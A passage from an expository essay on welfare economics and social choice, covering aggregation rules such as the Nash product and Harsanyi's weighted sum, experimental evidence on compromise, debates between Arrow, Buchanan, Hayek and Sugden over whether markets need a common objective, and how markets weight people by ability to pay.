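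Once the scores are comparable, several rules can be used to choose between the options, and they give different results. The utilitarian rule adds the scores and selects the park. Maximin selects housing, because its lowest score is higher than the lowest score of either alternative. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the scores and selects the farm. Under this rule, a low score reduces the total sharply, but everyone else's scores still count. The scores don't need a common unit, since doubling Tom's doubles all three products and leaves their ranking unchanged. They do need an agreed zero from which to measure each person's gains.

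Each rule therefore rests on a moral judgement about how to trade off one person's interests against another's. With numbers that are comparable across people, we can state that judgement precisely, but we still have to make it.

Grading the options still requires the comparison, because the method works only if "good" means roughly the same to everyone. If residents mark each option excellent, good, acceptable or poor, society can rank the options by their middle grade, and this meets versions of all Arrow's conditions. Late in life Arrow acknowledged that his framework had left this possibility out. But if Tom might call a disaster "acceptable" and Maria might call a mild disappointment "poor", the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a similar impossibility result applies.

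### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi seemed to derive the utilitarian rule from assumptions about choices between lotteries, such as one with a 50 per cent chance of the park and a 50 per cent chance of the farm. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, chooses among lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too.

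From these assumptions it follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

*W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ*

If two lotteries give everyone the same expected utility, society is indifferent between them, so *W*, which ranks lotteries for society, can depend only on people's expected utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes puts each person's expected utility halfway between its two values, and puts *W* halfway too. A quantity that always averages along with its inputs in this way is a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If society must also favour any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, the weights can all be positive.

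Harsanyi avoided Arrow's theorem by representing people's preferences with numbers rather than rankings, and by taking those preferences as fixed. He did not require society's ranking to stay consistent if they changed.

The theorem does not specify the weights. With equal weights, the park scores highest in the table. Counting Tom's numbers four times makes the farm best, and counting them six times makes housing best. All three sets of weights fit Harsanyi's assumptions. Because the units on Tom's scale are arbitrary, equal weights have no special standing unless someone has first worked out how his scale compares with the others, which is the interpersonal comparison that Arrow excluded.

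Sen raised a different objection, which John Weymark later developed. The numbers in Harsanyi's theorem represent how people choose between gambles, and treating them as amounts of welfare requires a further assumption. Suppose everyone is cautious about risk, so that each person's number is the square root of their welfare. In one outcome, two people have welfare of 16 and 0, for a total of 16. In another they have 9 and 4, for a total of 13. The square roots add up to 4 in the first outcome and 5 in the second. Harsanyi's rule therefore favours the second outcome, while the utilitarian rule of maximising total welfare favours the first.

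The philosopher John Broome has suggested, as a partial defence, that we may have no clearer idea of amounts of good than the one we get from weighing them under risk. That would give the numbers a meaning, but it would not settle how one person's numbers compare with another's.

Harsanyi also assumes that society should treat lotteries as an individual does, which is open to doubt. Suppose Maria and Tom need the same flat equally. With equal weights, giving it to Maria, giving it to Tom and tossing a coin all have the same value. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin toss is better, because it gives both a fair chance. Harsanyi's result also requires everyone to agree about the probabilities, and people often disagree.

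### Fair shares

In *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* (2011), Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet avoided Arrow's impossibility result in another way. They relied on people's rankings without comparing happiness, but used more of each ranking than Arrow's independence condition permits.

An example of Fleurbaey's shows why the extra information matters. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. If neither would rather have the other's basket, the division is free of envy, which many people would count in its favour. Checking this requires knowing how Ann and Bob feel about swapping baskets. But if the choice is only between the present division and one that moves an apple and an orange from Bob to Ann, the swap is an "irrelevant" alternative, and independence rules out using their preferences about it.

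Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition. When society compares two outcomes, it may also consider which other outcomes each person finds exactly as good as either one. Arrow's other conditions can then all hold together.

One such ranking measures each person's position by the share of all goods that they would consider as good as what they have. Suppose an economy has 10 apples and 10 loaves, and Maria and Tom both value a basket by multiplying its number of apples by its number of loaves. (Adding the logarithms of the two numbers would rank baskets the same way.) If Tom has 1 apple and 9 loaves, he considers that as good as 3 of each, so his share is 30 per cent. The ranking then places one division of the goods above another if its smallest share is larger.

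| Maria's basket | Tom's basket | Maria's share | Tom's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 apples, 9 loaves | 1 apple, 1 loaf | 90% | 10% |
| 9 apples, 1 loaf | 1 apple, 9 loaves | 30% | 30% |
| 5 apples, 5 loaves | 5 apples, 5 loaves | 50% | 50% |

The equal division ranks first. The division in which each person has too much of one good ranks second, although it is wasteful, and the lopsided but efficient division ranks last. Pareto efficiency alone could not rank the last two against each other.

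This approach does answer the claim that people's rankings can never support a social objective, but it is not neutral. It gives absolute priority to the person with the smallest share, however small their gain and however large the loss to others. Fleurbaey and Maniquet showed that this extreme priority can follow from a mild preference for transfers from rich to poor, combined with the Pareto principle and their weaker independence condition. The approach also holds people responsible for how much welfare they get from what they have. If illness halved Tom's enjoyment of every basket, his ranking of baskets would stay the same and his measured share would not fall. Anyone who thinks society owes him more for that reason has to compare welfare between people.

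### Which rules people use

If every rule for combining preferences involves a value judgement, people may still tend to make the same one. To study this, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, had students choose on behalf of groups of five strangers. The students saw how each stranger ranked three options, and knew that any of their decisions might affect a real group. Some decisions assigned work tasks and others sent a donation to a Swiss political party. The students had nothing to gain from the result. The study then statistically matched each student's choices to the rule that fitted them best.

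Few students followed the majority. Most behaved as if they were giving points for each place in a ranking, as in the Borda count, and more than 60 per cent used points that favour compromise even more strongly than Borda's do. These students thought it more important to move someone from their last choice to their second than from their second to their first.

Suppose three residents prefer a park to housing and housing to a farm, while two have the reverse ranking. The park wins both a majority vote and the Borda count. But two residents rank the park last, and nobody ranks housing last. Anyone who thinks a second place is worth more than three-fifths of a first place will choose housing.

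The students also broke Arrow's independence condition. Their choices stayed consistent when the researchers withdrew an option they had not chosen but still showed where the strangers had ranked it, but often changed when the researchers removed it from the rankings as well. The students seem to have used the unavailable option to judge how strongly people felt. If Tom ranks the park below something that everyone dislikes, he probably dislikes the park strongly. The students also gave weight to the ranks themselves.

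People sampled from the general populations of the United States and Sweden used a very similar mix of rules when dividing money between charities. In *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, a 2024 revision of the paper, Ambuehl and Bernheim conclude that most people care more about sparing others their worst outcome than about giving them their best.

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) gave people numbers instead of rankings and tested whether their choices fit adding or multiplying each group's benefits. American adults imagined a health department choosing between three proposals that affected three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". The proposals changed waiting times, travel times, years of life or the cost of a visit. In one case, a proposal would save two groups $101 a visit and the third group $1, while another would save every group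 $51. The unequal proposal has the higher sum (203 to 153), but the equal one has the higher product (132,651 to 10,201).

Where the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the highest product 54 per cent of the time, the one with the highest sum 17 per cent of the time, and the third proposal otherwise. With a bar chart designed to make the sum easy to see, the figures for the product and the sum were 76 and 12 per cent. Participants also preferred the product to maximin and to versions of the sum that subtract a penalty for inequality.

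The charts matter because many people struggled without them. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42 per cent of participants without a chart chose it, compared with 64 to 76 per cent of those with one. Moore and colleagues do not think participants were multiplying in their heads. Disagreements between the rules can be rare. They occurred in 162 of 19,657 scenarios (about 0.8 per cent) when every outcome was 1, 51 or 101, but about 17 per cent of the time when outcomes were drawn at random from 1 to 101.

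Which proposal has the higher product also depends on the baseline from which gains are measured. If each group had already saved $100 a visit and that saving were counted too, the unequal proposal would have the higher product, at 4,080,501 against 3,442,951, even though each group's gain from either proposal would be unchanged. Choosing to multiply gains therefore does not settle what people are owed before the bargaining begins.

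The two experiments suggest that ordinary people judging others' conflicts share a reluctance to let anyone do very badly for the sake of a higher total or a bigger majority. This is evidence of a widely shared value in the places studied, but agreement among bystanders does not make a rule neutral towards the people who lose under it.

In 1961 the mathematician Edmund Eisenberg studied shoppers who would buy twice as much of everything if their budgets doubled. If utility is measured so that doubling a person's basket doubles their utility, a competitive market among such shoppers with equal budgets maximises the Nash product, which is the product of their utilities. If budgets differ, the market still maximises a product, but someone with twice the money counts as two people.

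## The case that a market needs no common objective

Three residents who share a plot of land have to agree on how to use it, but they don't have to agree on breakfast, because each can buy their own. Some economists think most market activity is like buying breakfast, so it is a mistake to ask what a market maximises. On this view, Arrow's theorem is not a problem for markets, because nobody needs the social ranking that the theorem rules out.

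### Society is not a person

Economists of the 1930s and 1940s often gave governments an objective without asking where it came from. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1947 that a social welfare function might express the ethical beliefs of a benevolent despot, a misanthrope or God. As the Cold War set in, politicians and natural scientists began to ask economists whose values they were using, as Cherrier and Fleury relate in *Whose values?* (2014). The American economist James Buchanan gave one answer in 1949, when he wrote that the state had "no ends other than those of its individual members".

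In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), Buchanan used this idea to criticize Arrow. He argued that calling a society's choices rational or irrational treats society as a being that exists apart from its members. In a market there isn't even a collective decision to assess. Maria buys rye bread, Tom buys white, and the baker decides how much of each to bake. The town eats 40 rye loaves and 60 white ones, but nobody chose those totals. Buchanan concluded that market choice is exactly as consistent as the individual choices that make it up.

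Buchanan did not want voting to be consistent either, even though it does produce a collective decision. When majorities cycle, every decision is provisional and today's losers can return with a new coalition, while a consistent majority could get its way indefinitely. Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls this argument a confusion, because Arrow's ranking covers only what society could do today and leaves people free to choose differently tomorrow, when they know more or want something else. That is true, but it does not fully answer Buchanan, because a stable majority will win again tomorrow if nobody's preferences change, whereas a cycle gives each faction some hope of winning.

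Buchanan later went further in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter he wrote with the economist Gordon Tullock. They saw no reason to expect group decisions to form an orderly ranking, or to think such a ranking desirable.

By 1964 Buchanan was telling economists to study exchange instead of the best use of society's resources. In his example, Robinson Crusoe, alone on the island, has to decide how to spend his time and materials, and that problem has a best solution. Once Friday arrives, the two men have different interests and can both gain by cooperating, but there is no single set of aims for a solution to serve. A market is a large number of such arrangements, and Buchanan wrote that it "is not a means toward the accomplishment of anything".

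### Different aims, shared rules

Friedrich Hayek reached a similar conclusion by asking what a planner would need to know. Suppose a planner has a tonne of steel that could become hospital beds, bicycles or ploughs. To choose, the planner must rank these uses, and a plan for a whole economy requires a ranking of everything. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek wrote that such a plan presupposes "a complete ethical code", and that none exists. People disagree about many of these priorities, and they have never formed a view about most of them because in a free society they haven't needed to.

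Boettke and Leeson point out in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making* that this argument does not depend on people being selfish. Hayek's premise was that nobody can imagine more than a small part of what everyone else needs, so each person's scale of values is partial. A volunteer at a school for the blind and a volunteer at a refugee camp may be equally generous and still disagree about where the next £1,000 should go.

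Hayek warned that voters might agree to have a plan before they agreed on what it was for. He compared them to people who commit to a journey together without deciding where to go. The voters' representatives would then quarrel over every detail, and the public would grow impatient and hand the planning to someone who could impose an answer. So a democracy could have a coherent plan only by giving up democratic control of it.

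Hayek's argument is strong against a single plan for an entire economy, which was his target. It is much weaker against a pollution tax or a public library, since voters can agree on either without ranking everything else. Hayek accepted that governments should act where citizens broadly agree, but objected to extending democratic decision-making beyond that point.

Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that in a market each man can in effect vote for the colour of tie he wants and get it, without finding out what the majority prefers. If three of five residents like white bread and two like rye, a vote to choose one bread for the town satisfies three people, while a bakery that sells both satisfies all five. Buchanan had made the same point in 1954, when he called the market the only system of proportional representation likely to work at all.

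Friedman acknowledged that this can't work for goods like national defence, where one citizen can't have a large army and another a small one. The same is true of the river and the mill. Even bread requires enough buyers, because a baker who must sell twenty rye loaves to cover the cost of a batch won't bake a batch for two customers. So the argument from diversity is strongest for goods that people use separately and that producers can make cheaply in small quantities.

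Hayek thought that markets served a purpose. In 1976 he wrote that policy should aim to increase equally any person's chances of achieving their own purposes, without knowing who that person is or what those purposes are. People could then agree on rules without agreeing on what to use them for. Sugden (2024), in *Hayek, Buchanan and the justification of the market*, identifies this as a real difference between Hayek and Buchanan. Hayek treated the price system as a solution to a problem that every society faces, whereas Buchanan refused to call it a solution to anything.

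Hayek's version is easier to defend because it gives a reason to prefer markets to other arrangements. But it reintroduces a common objective, one for people's chances instead of outcomes. Suppose a new patent law would greatly improve an inventor's chances and slightly improve a farm worker's. Hayek's aim is to increase chances equally, so anyone applying it has to compare the two gains.

### Arrow's reply

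Arrow answered his critics in the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, where, according to Denis, he wrote that their criticisms, including Buchanan's, were "based on misunderstandings of my position". He used "collective rationality" to mean only that the choices a society would make, given its members' preferences, fit together into an ordering, without implying a group mind. He had already rejected what he called the "organism approach" to social problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem* likewise describes "preference" in this field as partly a term of art.

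Arrow also meant his theorem to cover markets. Voting and trading both turn many people's tastes into one result for society, and he deliberately ignored the differences between them. In a footnote he argued that the market meets his independence condition and so must fail the requirement of a consistent ranking. He connected this failure with a difficulty economists already knew, that a community's valuation of two sets of goods depends on how its income is divided.

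For example, suppose a town can produce either 12 apples and 8 loaves or 8 apples and 12 loaves. The first option leaves most of the income with Tom, who prefers bread. His spending drives the price of a loaf to £2, while an apple costs £1. The second leaves most of the income with Maria, who prefers apples, so an apple costs £2 and a loaf £1.

| | Value of 12 apples and 8 loaves | Value of 8 apples and 12 loaves |
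|---|---|---|
| Prices when Tom has most of the income | £28 | £32 |
| Prices when Maria has most of the income | £32 | £28 |

Whichever option the town has, market prices put a higher value on the other.

Buchanan could reply that no shopper has to compare the two options. But a council deciding whether to subsidise orchards does, and it will reach contradictory conclusions if it relies on prices.

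Arrow was right that his theorem does not assume a group mind, and Buchanan's charge that it does is the weakest part of his case. Buchanan's better point is that a process can be useful without producing a ranking. The economist Peter Hammond describes the competitive market as a social choice rule that need not maximise any ranking, which is consistent with both men's points.

The dispute resumed in 2023, when James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that anyone who rejects social welfare functions must also reject markets, because one of these functions guides what markets do. Adam Martin, an economist at Texas Tech University, replied on the website Econlib that this was like saying that supply and demand diagrams guide markets. A social welfare function is a tool for judging outcomes, and Martin thought it had never been an important one.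 He wrote that neither markets nor democracies combine preferences into a coherent ordering, and asked, "So what?" In his view, we can judge them by efficiency, innovation, natural rights, economic growth, virtue or mere agreement.

Broughel answered, also on Econlib, that researchers regularly use social welfare functions to study climate change, taxation and growth. He argued that economists can write equations that correspond to what markets do and then ask whether the result is good, which he considered another way of expressing Adam Smith's idea of the invisible hand. When a reader challenged him to write down the American social welfare function, he described a test in which a project must benefit both people in the aggregate and some specific person today.

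As Broughel says, a market can act as if it were maximising something, as it does in Eisenberg's model of shoppers. But a formula that describes what a market maximises is not by itself a reason to want more of it. Growth and natural rights, which are both on Martin's list, may require opposite policies, as when a railway needs land that its owner won't sell. Anyone who values both then needs some way to choose between them.

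### Judging a market by the opportunities it gives

The British economist Robert Sugden developed the most precise version of the view that markets need no common objective. He starts from the claim that people's preferences are often too unstable to serve as a standard. Suppose Maria buys whichever juice is at eye level. If the shop rearranges its shelves, she buys a different one, and an economist who wants to satisfy her preferences can't say which juice she prefers.

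Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, therefore judges trading arrangements by what they allow people to do. An arrangement gives each person a set of trades to choose from. Sugden assumes that people always value more money, but assumes nothing else about what they want. A trade is "dominated" for Tom if the arrangement offers him another that leaves him with the same goods and more money, since he would then have no reason to choose the first. An arrangement meets Sugden's Opportunity Criterion if it satisfies two conditions:

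- The trades people choose fit together, so that whatever one person buys, someone else sells.
- Any other combination of trades that is possible with the goods available is either already open to people or includes a dominated trade for at least one of them.

In other words, people never lack the opportunity to make a set of trades that they might all conceivably want.

A ban on selling apples fails this test. It meets the first condition trivially, because nobody trades. But Maria could sell Tom 3 apples for £3, and the ban does not offer either of them the same exchange on better terms. The ban fails even if neither wants to trade that day. Pareto efficiency is less demanding, since the ban would violate it only if they wanted to trade.

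Sugden's main result is that every competitive equilibrium meets the criterion. Suppose apples cost £1 and everyone can buy or sell at that price. For any possible combination of trades, we can work out what each person gains or loses in money, counting each apple as £1. These amounts add up to zero, because one person's purchase is another's sale. If each amount is zero, everyone is trading at the market price, which they could do already. Otherwise somebody is losing. For example, Tom might be paying £5 for 3 apples that he could buy on the market for £3, so his trade is dominated. The proof resembles that of the first welfare theorem, but it involves no claim about which basket anyone prefers.

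A stronger version of the criterion applies the test to every group within the economy, including groups of one, so each person must be free to keep what they have. Competitive equilibria pass this test too, but in a very small economy, other arrangements can also pass. Suppose Tom pays £3 to buy an apple but receives only £1 if he sells one, while Maria pays £1 to buy and receives £3 if she sells. This arrangement passes if Tom and Maria are the only people in the economy. It fails if there are two people in Tom's position, because it does not let them trade with each other at £2. Sugden proved that if an arrangement still passes however many copies of each person are added, it must be almost identical to a market with one price for each good.

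These theorems improve on Buchanan's position. They explain what is good about a competitive market without giving society an objective, and they hold even if shoppers are inconsistent. But they assume that prices exist at which markets clear. Sugden showed that such prices exist under certain assumptions about how people's choices respond to prices, and he defended those assumptions as plausible generalisations about behaviour.

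The criterion also leaves a lot out. Sugden acknowledges that it doesn't cover distribution, so a market passes even if Maria starts with nine-tenths of the food. It describes people's opportunities only in terms of the goods and money they end up with, so a market could also pass even if a mill polluted the river. And because an arrangement either passes or fails, the criterion can't be used to rank two failing arrangements, although governments often have to choose between them.

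### What people can actually achieve

Amartya Sen had considered a similar defence of markets about thirty years earlier. In a note to *The Moral Standing of the Market* (1985), he observed that economists could replace Pareto efficiency with a standard based on freedom. A market would meet that standard if nobody could have more freedom to pursue their aims without someone else having less. Defenders of markets could then largely drop the assumption that people are self-interested, since a person can be free to pursue generous aims as well as selfish ones.

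Sen agreed that access to markets is enormously valuable, since most people don't produce what they need to survive and would die if they could not trade. He was less impressed by Hayek's emphasis on results that nobody designed, because the customer meant to get dinner even though the butcher may not have been aiming at that. Sen thought Smith had shown how markets coordinate and fulfil different people's aims, which is a reason to look at how well they do it.

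Robert Nozick defended people's right to trade what they own regardless of the results. Sen replied that it is "very hard to see" why such rights should remain absolute when the results of exercising them are plainly terrible. His research on famines supported this objection. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he showed that people have starved while food was available, because their wages or the prices of what they sold had collapsed and they could no longer afford it. This can happen even when every sale is voluntary and legal.

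The famine is also a problem for Buchanan's argument. He was right that society has no complete ranking of outcomes, but nobody needs one to conclude that mass starvation is worse than a tax that would prevent it. Someone can judge a market by its results in clear cases like this without having an opinion on whether a town should eat more rye bread.

*Markets and Freedoms* (1993) takes up the language of *Free to Choose*, Milton and Rose Friedman's 1980 defence of markets. In it, Sen argues that if freedom is the reason to value markets, we should reassess what they can be expected to do for it, including where they fall short. In his wider work, Sen measures freedom by what people are able to do and be. Suppose Tom and Maria each have £50 and shop at the same prices. By Sugden's criterion, nothing about this market needs correcting. But if Tom uses a wheelchair and has to spend £30 on a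 taxi to see a friend or get to work, the same budget gives him much less freedom in this sense.

To meet this standard, a market must do more than permit people to trade. The standard is also harder to apply, because someone has to decide which abilities matter and how to compare Tom's mobility with Maria's education. Buchanan wanted to keep such judgements out of economics. Without them, however, a market can count as a success for freedom even when some of the people in it can do very little.

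### Who chooses the rules?

Before Maria can sell an apple, she has to own it. People rarely dispute who owns an apple, but the residents by the river may dispute whether the mill has a right to discharge waste or they have a right to clean water. The market can't settle that dispute, because nobody can buy or sell a right until the law establishes who holds it. So people who want incompatible things must agree at least on the rules under which they trade.

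Buchanan answered by distinguishing the rules of a game from the moves people make within it. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), he and Tullock asked what rules self-interested people would accept before knowing how each later decision would affect them. Under a rule for group decisions, a person faces what they called external costs, the harm from decisions other people may impose on her, and decision-making costs, the time and effort needed to reach agreement. As a rule requires more people to consent, external costs tend to fall and decision-making costs tend to rise.

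Suppose a resident expects a simple majority to cost her £50 a year in unwelcome decisions and £10 in time spent bargaining. If four-fifths of the town must agree, she expects the costs to be £15 and £25. Under unanimity nobody can impose anything on her, but bargaining would cost £200. She would choose the four-fifths rule because its total cost, £40, is the lowest.

People can use the same reasoning to decide what to leave to individuals. A colleague's car may be an eyesore, but most people would put up with it rather than have a committee choose theirs. Villagers might, however, organise fire protection together, either voluntarily or through their government.

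Buchanan and Tullock considered unanimity the ideal and saw any other rule as a way to save some of the time and effort of reaching it. They thought this less utopian than it sounds, since a buyer and a seller also have conflicting interests and still make bargains that both accept.

Arrow found it ironic that Buchanan, who denied that society chooses, put the choice of a constitution at the centre of his theory. People can agree on rules without sharing any other aim, so the two positions don't quite contradict each other. But Buchanan's theory does imply that a market rests on at least one collective choice.

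A bigger gap in the theory is the initial definition of property rights. Buchanan and Tullock said openly that they would "jump over" it because, until someone has defined those rights, "we do not really know what individuals we are discussing". They assumed that everyone gains from having some definition, which is plausible, but the mill and the residents want different ones. As with Coase's rancher and farmer, the initial right determines who must pay whom, and if the mill holds it, requiring unanimity for any change gives the mill a veto.

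Sugden points out that a market exchange needs consent only from the people who own the things being exchanged, not from everyone it affects. Suppose a new bakery opens and the established baker has to cut her price from £3 to £2.50 to keep selling 100 loaves a day. She loses £50 a day on those loaves, and her customers gain £50. If she could veto the new bakery, she probably would. If everyone could veto every trade, inventors and entrepreneurs would have to share their gains with the whole of society and would have little reason to seek those gains. Defenders of markets therefore have to show that everyone, including people who will sometimes lose, has reason to accept the rules, since they can't say that everyone has agreed to each result.

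According to Sugden, Buchanan never did this. He came closest in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), where he argued that people living in a lawless struggle would gain by agreeing on property rights they could trade. That argument shows that a market is better than mutual plunder, but not that it is better than other ways of organising an economy.

Hayek offered something like the missing argument. In 1976 he wrote that the best society is the one we would choose if chance alone decided our starting place in it. He also supported a minimum income for people who could not earn one, but denied that they had a moral claim to wealth that others had taken risks to create. Sugden sees an inconsistency. People who don't know whether they will be the new baker or the ruined one would probably want some insurance as a condition of accepting the market. If so, those who lose from the market have a claim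 on those who gain.

People also differ on how much insurance to provide. A cautious person may want a generous scheme, while a confident one may want lower taxes. Unlike with bread, the market can't give each of them what they want, because the scheme works only if the lucky can't opt out once they know they are lucky.

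## The case that markets weight people by their ability to pay

Some people start with far more money than others, whatever rules they trade under. Egalitarian critics object that a market then gives the wishes of the rich more weight than those of the poor. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, made it possible to calculate how much more. He showed that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, though his aim was to find a new proof that equilibrium prices exist, not to criticise markets. Harsanyi had argued for an objective of this form but left the weights open. In Negishi's sum, each person's weight is one divided by their marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility they would get from one more pound.

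### Where the weights come from

Negishi assumed that each extra unit of a good adds no more to a person's utility than the one before. Given competitive prices, the result then follows in three steps.

1. Shoppers stop rearranging their spending when the last pound adds the same utility whichever good they spend it on. Call this amount *λᵢ* for person *i*. If a loaf costs *p*, the last loaf that person buys adds *λᵢp*.
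2. Imagine a planner who divides up the goods to maximise *a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ*. The planner has finished when moving a little bread from one person to another no longer raises the sum. At that point the utility of the last loaf, multiplied by the person's weight, is the same for everyone who eats bread.
3. Now take the market outcome and set each weight *aᵢ* to 1/*λᵢ*. The last loaf counts for *λᵢp*/*λᵢ* = *p*, whoever has it. The same is true of every other good, so the planner would leave the market outcome alone.

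In an economy where Maria owns 9 apples and 9 loaves and Tom owns 1 of each, if both have logarithmic utility, the last apple adds 1/9 to Maria's utility and 1 to Tom's, so their weights are 9 and 1. With logarithmic utility, people's weights are always proportional to their wealth.

How much more weight markets give a richer person depends on how quickly money loses its value to people as they get richer. Economists measure this with an elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, the logarithmic case, doubling someone's income halves what another pound is worth to them, and a higher elasticity means a steeper fall. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, on how the British government should compare present costs with future benefits, lists estimates from 1.0 to 1.5. At 1.5, markets give someone with nine times the wealth 27 times the weight.

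To prove that an equilibrium exists, Negishi started with arbitrary weights, found the best division of goods under them, and priced each person's basket. He raised the weight of anyone whose basket cost less than their income and lowered the weight of anyone whose basket cost more. He proved that under some set of weights, every basket fits its owner's budget and no further adjustment is needed. Nobody chooses those weights for being fair. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* post on the paper adds that the people with the least need for goods get the greatest weight.

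The complaint that the market gives Maria nine times Tom's weight assumes that the same basket would do each of them the same amount of good. The assumption is needed because the units of utility are arbitrary, so doubling all Tom's utility numbers would halve his weight without changing what he eats. An economist who refuses to compare people's utilities can't make the complaint, but can't claim that the market weights people equally either. The market does weight money equally, since one more pound adds the same amount to the weighted sum whether Maria or Tom receives it.

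### Need against payment

Suppose two patients want the last free appointment with a specialist, and the clinic auctions it. One has an income of $100,000 and a mild complaint, and the appointment would add 0.02 to his utility. The other has an income of $10,000 and is in constant pain, and it would add 0.1 to hers. Both have logarithmic utility of income. The most that someone with income *Y* would pay for a benefit *b* is the sum *w* that leaves them exactly as well off as before:

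ln(*Y* − *w*) + *b* = ln *Y*, so *w* = *Y*(1 − e^(−*b*))

He would pay about $1,980 and she would pay about $952, so he wins the auction even though he would benefit a fifth as much as she would. To outbid him, she would need a benefit of about 0.22, eleven times his.

A defender of markets could reply that she might prefer the money. If the appointment were already hers, she would sell it for anything above $1,052, and he would gladly pay that, so both would gain from the sale. This is right, and it shows that her real problem is a shortage of money. But in the auction the clinic keeps what he pays, so she gets neither the money nor the appointment.

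### Prices or rations

Rationing avoids the effect of wealth by giving everyone the same amount, but this is wasteful when some people need much more than others. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective…?*, worked out when prices do better and when rationing does. He defined each person's ideal amount as what they would buy if everyone had the same income, and judged each method by the average squared difference between what people receive and their ideal amount.

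Suppose four households share 40 sacks of winter fuel. Two live in draughty houses and two in snug ones, and in each pair one household is rich and the other poor. If their incomes were equal, each draughty house would take 14 sacks and each snug one 6. At the market-clearing price, each rich household buys 3 sacks more than it would with equal incomes, and each poor household buys 3 fewer.

| Household | Ideal | Equal ration | Market |
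|---|---|---|---|
| Draughty, rich | 14 | 10 | 17 |
| Draughty, poor | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Snug, rich | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Snug, poor | 6 | 10 | 3 |

The market does better than the ration here, because it is off from each household's ideal amount by 3 sacks and the ration is off by 4. This is true even though the market gives the rich household in the snug house almost as much as the poor one in the draughty house. If the houses were more alike, with ideal amounts of 12 and 8 sacks, the ration would do better, because it would be off by 2 and the market still by 3.

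Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of prices over rationing is

*δ* = *V*(*ε*) − *B*²*p*²*V*(*λ*)

Here *V*(*ε*) is the variance of people's needs, *V*(*λ*) is the variance of their marginal utility of income, *p* is the market-clearing price and *B* measures how strongly demand responds to price. In the table, *δ* is 16 − 9 = 7, so prices work better. With the more similar houses it is 4 − 9 = −5, so rationing works better. Other things being equal, a higher price strengthens the case for rationing, because differences in income then matter more.

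Without measuring anyone's utility, an official could estimate whether prices do better. They do if the variance of purchases among people with the same income is more than half the variance among everyone. The formula assumes that need and income are unrelated, and that officials can't tell who lives in a draughty house, since otherwise they would send the fuel there.

Weitzman acknowledged that caring about the distribution of one good, and not just about people's overall welfare, conflicts with standard welfare economics. If households could resell their rations, both parties to every sale would gain, but the fuel might end up in the snug houses. He thought society nevertheless cares how some goods are distributed, including basic food, medical care and legal aid. His model also leaves out what happens to the money that buyers pay, such as whether it goes to flood victims or to an oil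 billionaire. He warned that this "might just be the most relevant consideration of all".

### Redistributing within a market

In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) asked how a planner should design a market to maximise total utility when a pound is worth more to some people than to others and the planner can't tell who those people are. The competitive outcome is not always best. When the sellers are poorer than the buyers, the best design charges buyers more than sellers receive and gives the difference to the sellers' side in lump sums.

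For example, suppose 100 poor people own bicycles, and the lowest prices they would accept are spread evenly from £0 to £50. The 160 potential buyers are richer, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from £0 to £80. In a competitive market the price is £40 and 80 bicycles are sold. A tax of £10 a bicycle raises the price buyers pay to £45, lowers what sellers receive to £35, and reduces sales to 70. The tax raises £700, which gives each of the 100 owners £7 whether or not they sell. Overall, the owners gain £325 and the buyers lose £375.

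The missing £50 is the value lost because ten sales no longer happen. The tax still raises total utility if a pound is worth at least 16 per cent more to the owners than to the buyers, though someone who counts every pound equally will call it a mistake.

When people on the same side of a market are unequal and their behaviour in it reveals who is poor, it can be best to control the price, even though some people who want the good then go without. If most people who drop out of the bidding for a flat want it badly but can't afford it, a low rent and a lottery may do more good than a high rent. But if they drop out because they don't much want the flat, the lottery gives flats to people who don't much want them.

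In the *Supplement to “Redistribution Through Markets”* (2021), Dworczak and colleagues show that their model is equivalent to one in which the planner gives each person a welfare weight. To use the theory, a planner must therefore first judge how much each person's gains matter. A planner who thinks a pound is worth the same to everybody will keep the competitive price.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

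Many economists hoped to avoid that judgement. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed approving a change if the people who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, even if they never pay the compensation. Moving the appointment from the poorer patient to the richer one passes this test, because he would pay up to $1,980 for it and she would accept $1,052 to give it up.

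If the richer patient pays the poorer one for giving up her treatment, both are better off, and the change would have passed the Pareto test anyway. If he doesn't, she loses her treatment and gets nothing in return, even though he could have afforded to compensate her. The usual defence of allowing such changes without compensation is that governments make many decisions, so a person who loses from one will gain from another, and nearly everyone comes out ahead over the years. That is plausible among people of similar wealth, but much less so for the poorer patient, who will lose to the richer one again whenever her benefit is less than about ten times his.

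The test can also give contradictory results, as Tibor Scitovsky pointed out in 1941. Suppose a town can support an orchard or a bakery. With the orchard, Maria gets two apples and Tom gets one loaf. With the bakery, Maria gets one apple and Tom gets two loaves. Each would rather have an apple and a loaf than two apples or two loaves.

- If the town switches from the orchard to the bakery, Tom gains a loaf and Maria loses an apple. Tom could give her his extra loaf. She would then have an apple and a loaf, which she prefers to two apples, and he would have one loaf, as before. The switch passes.
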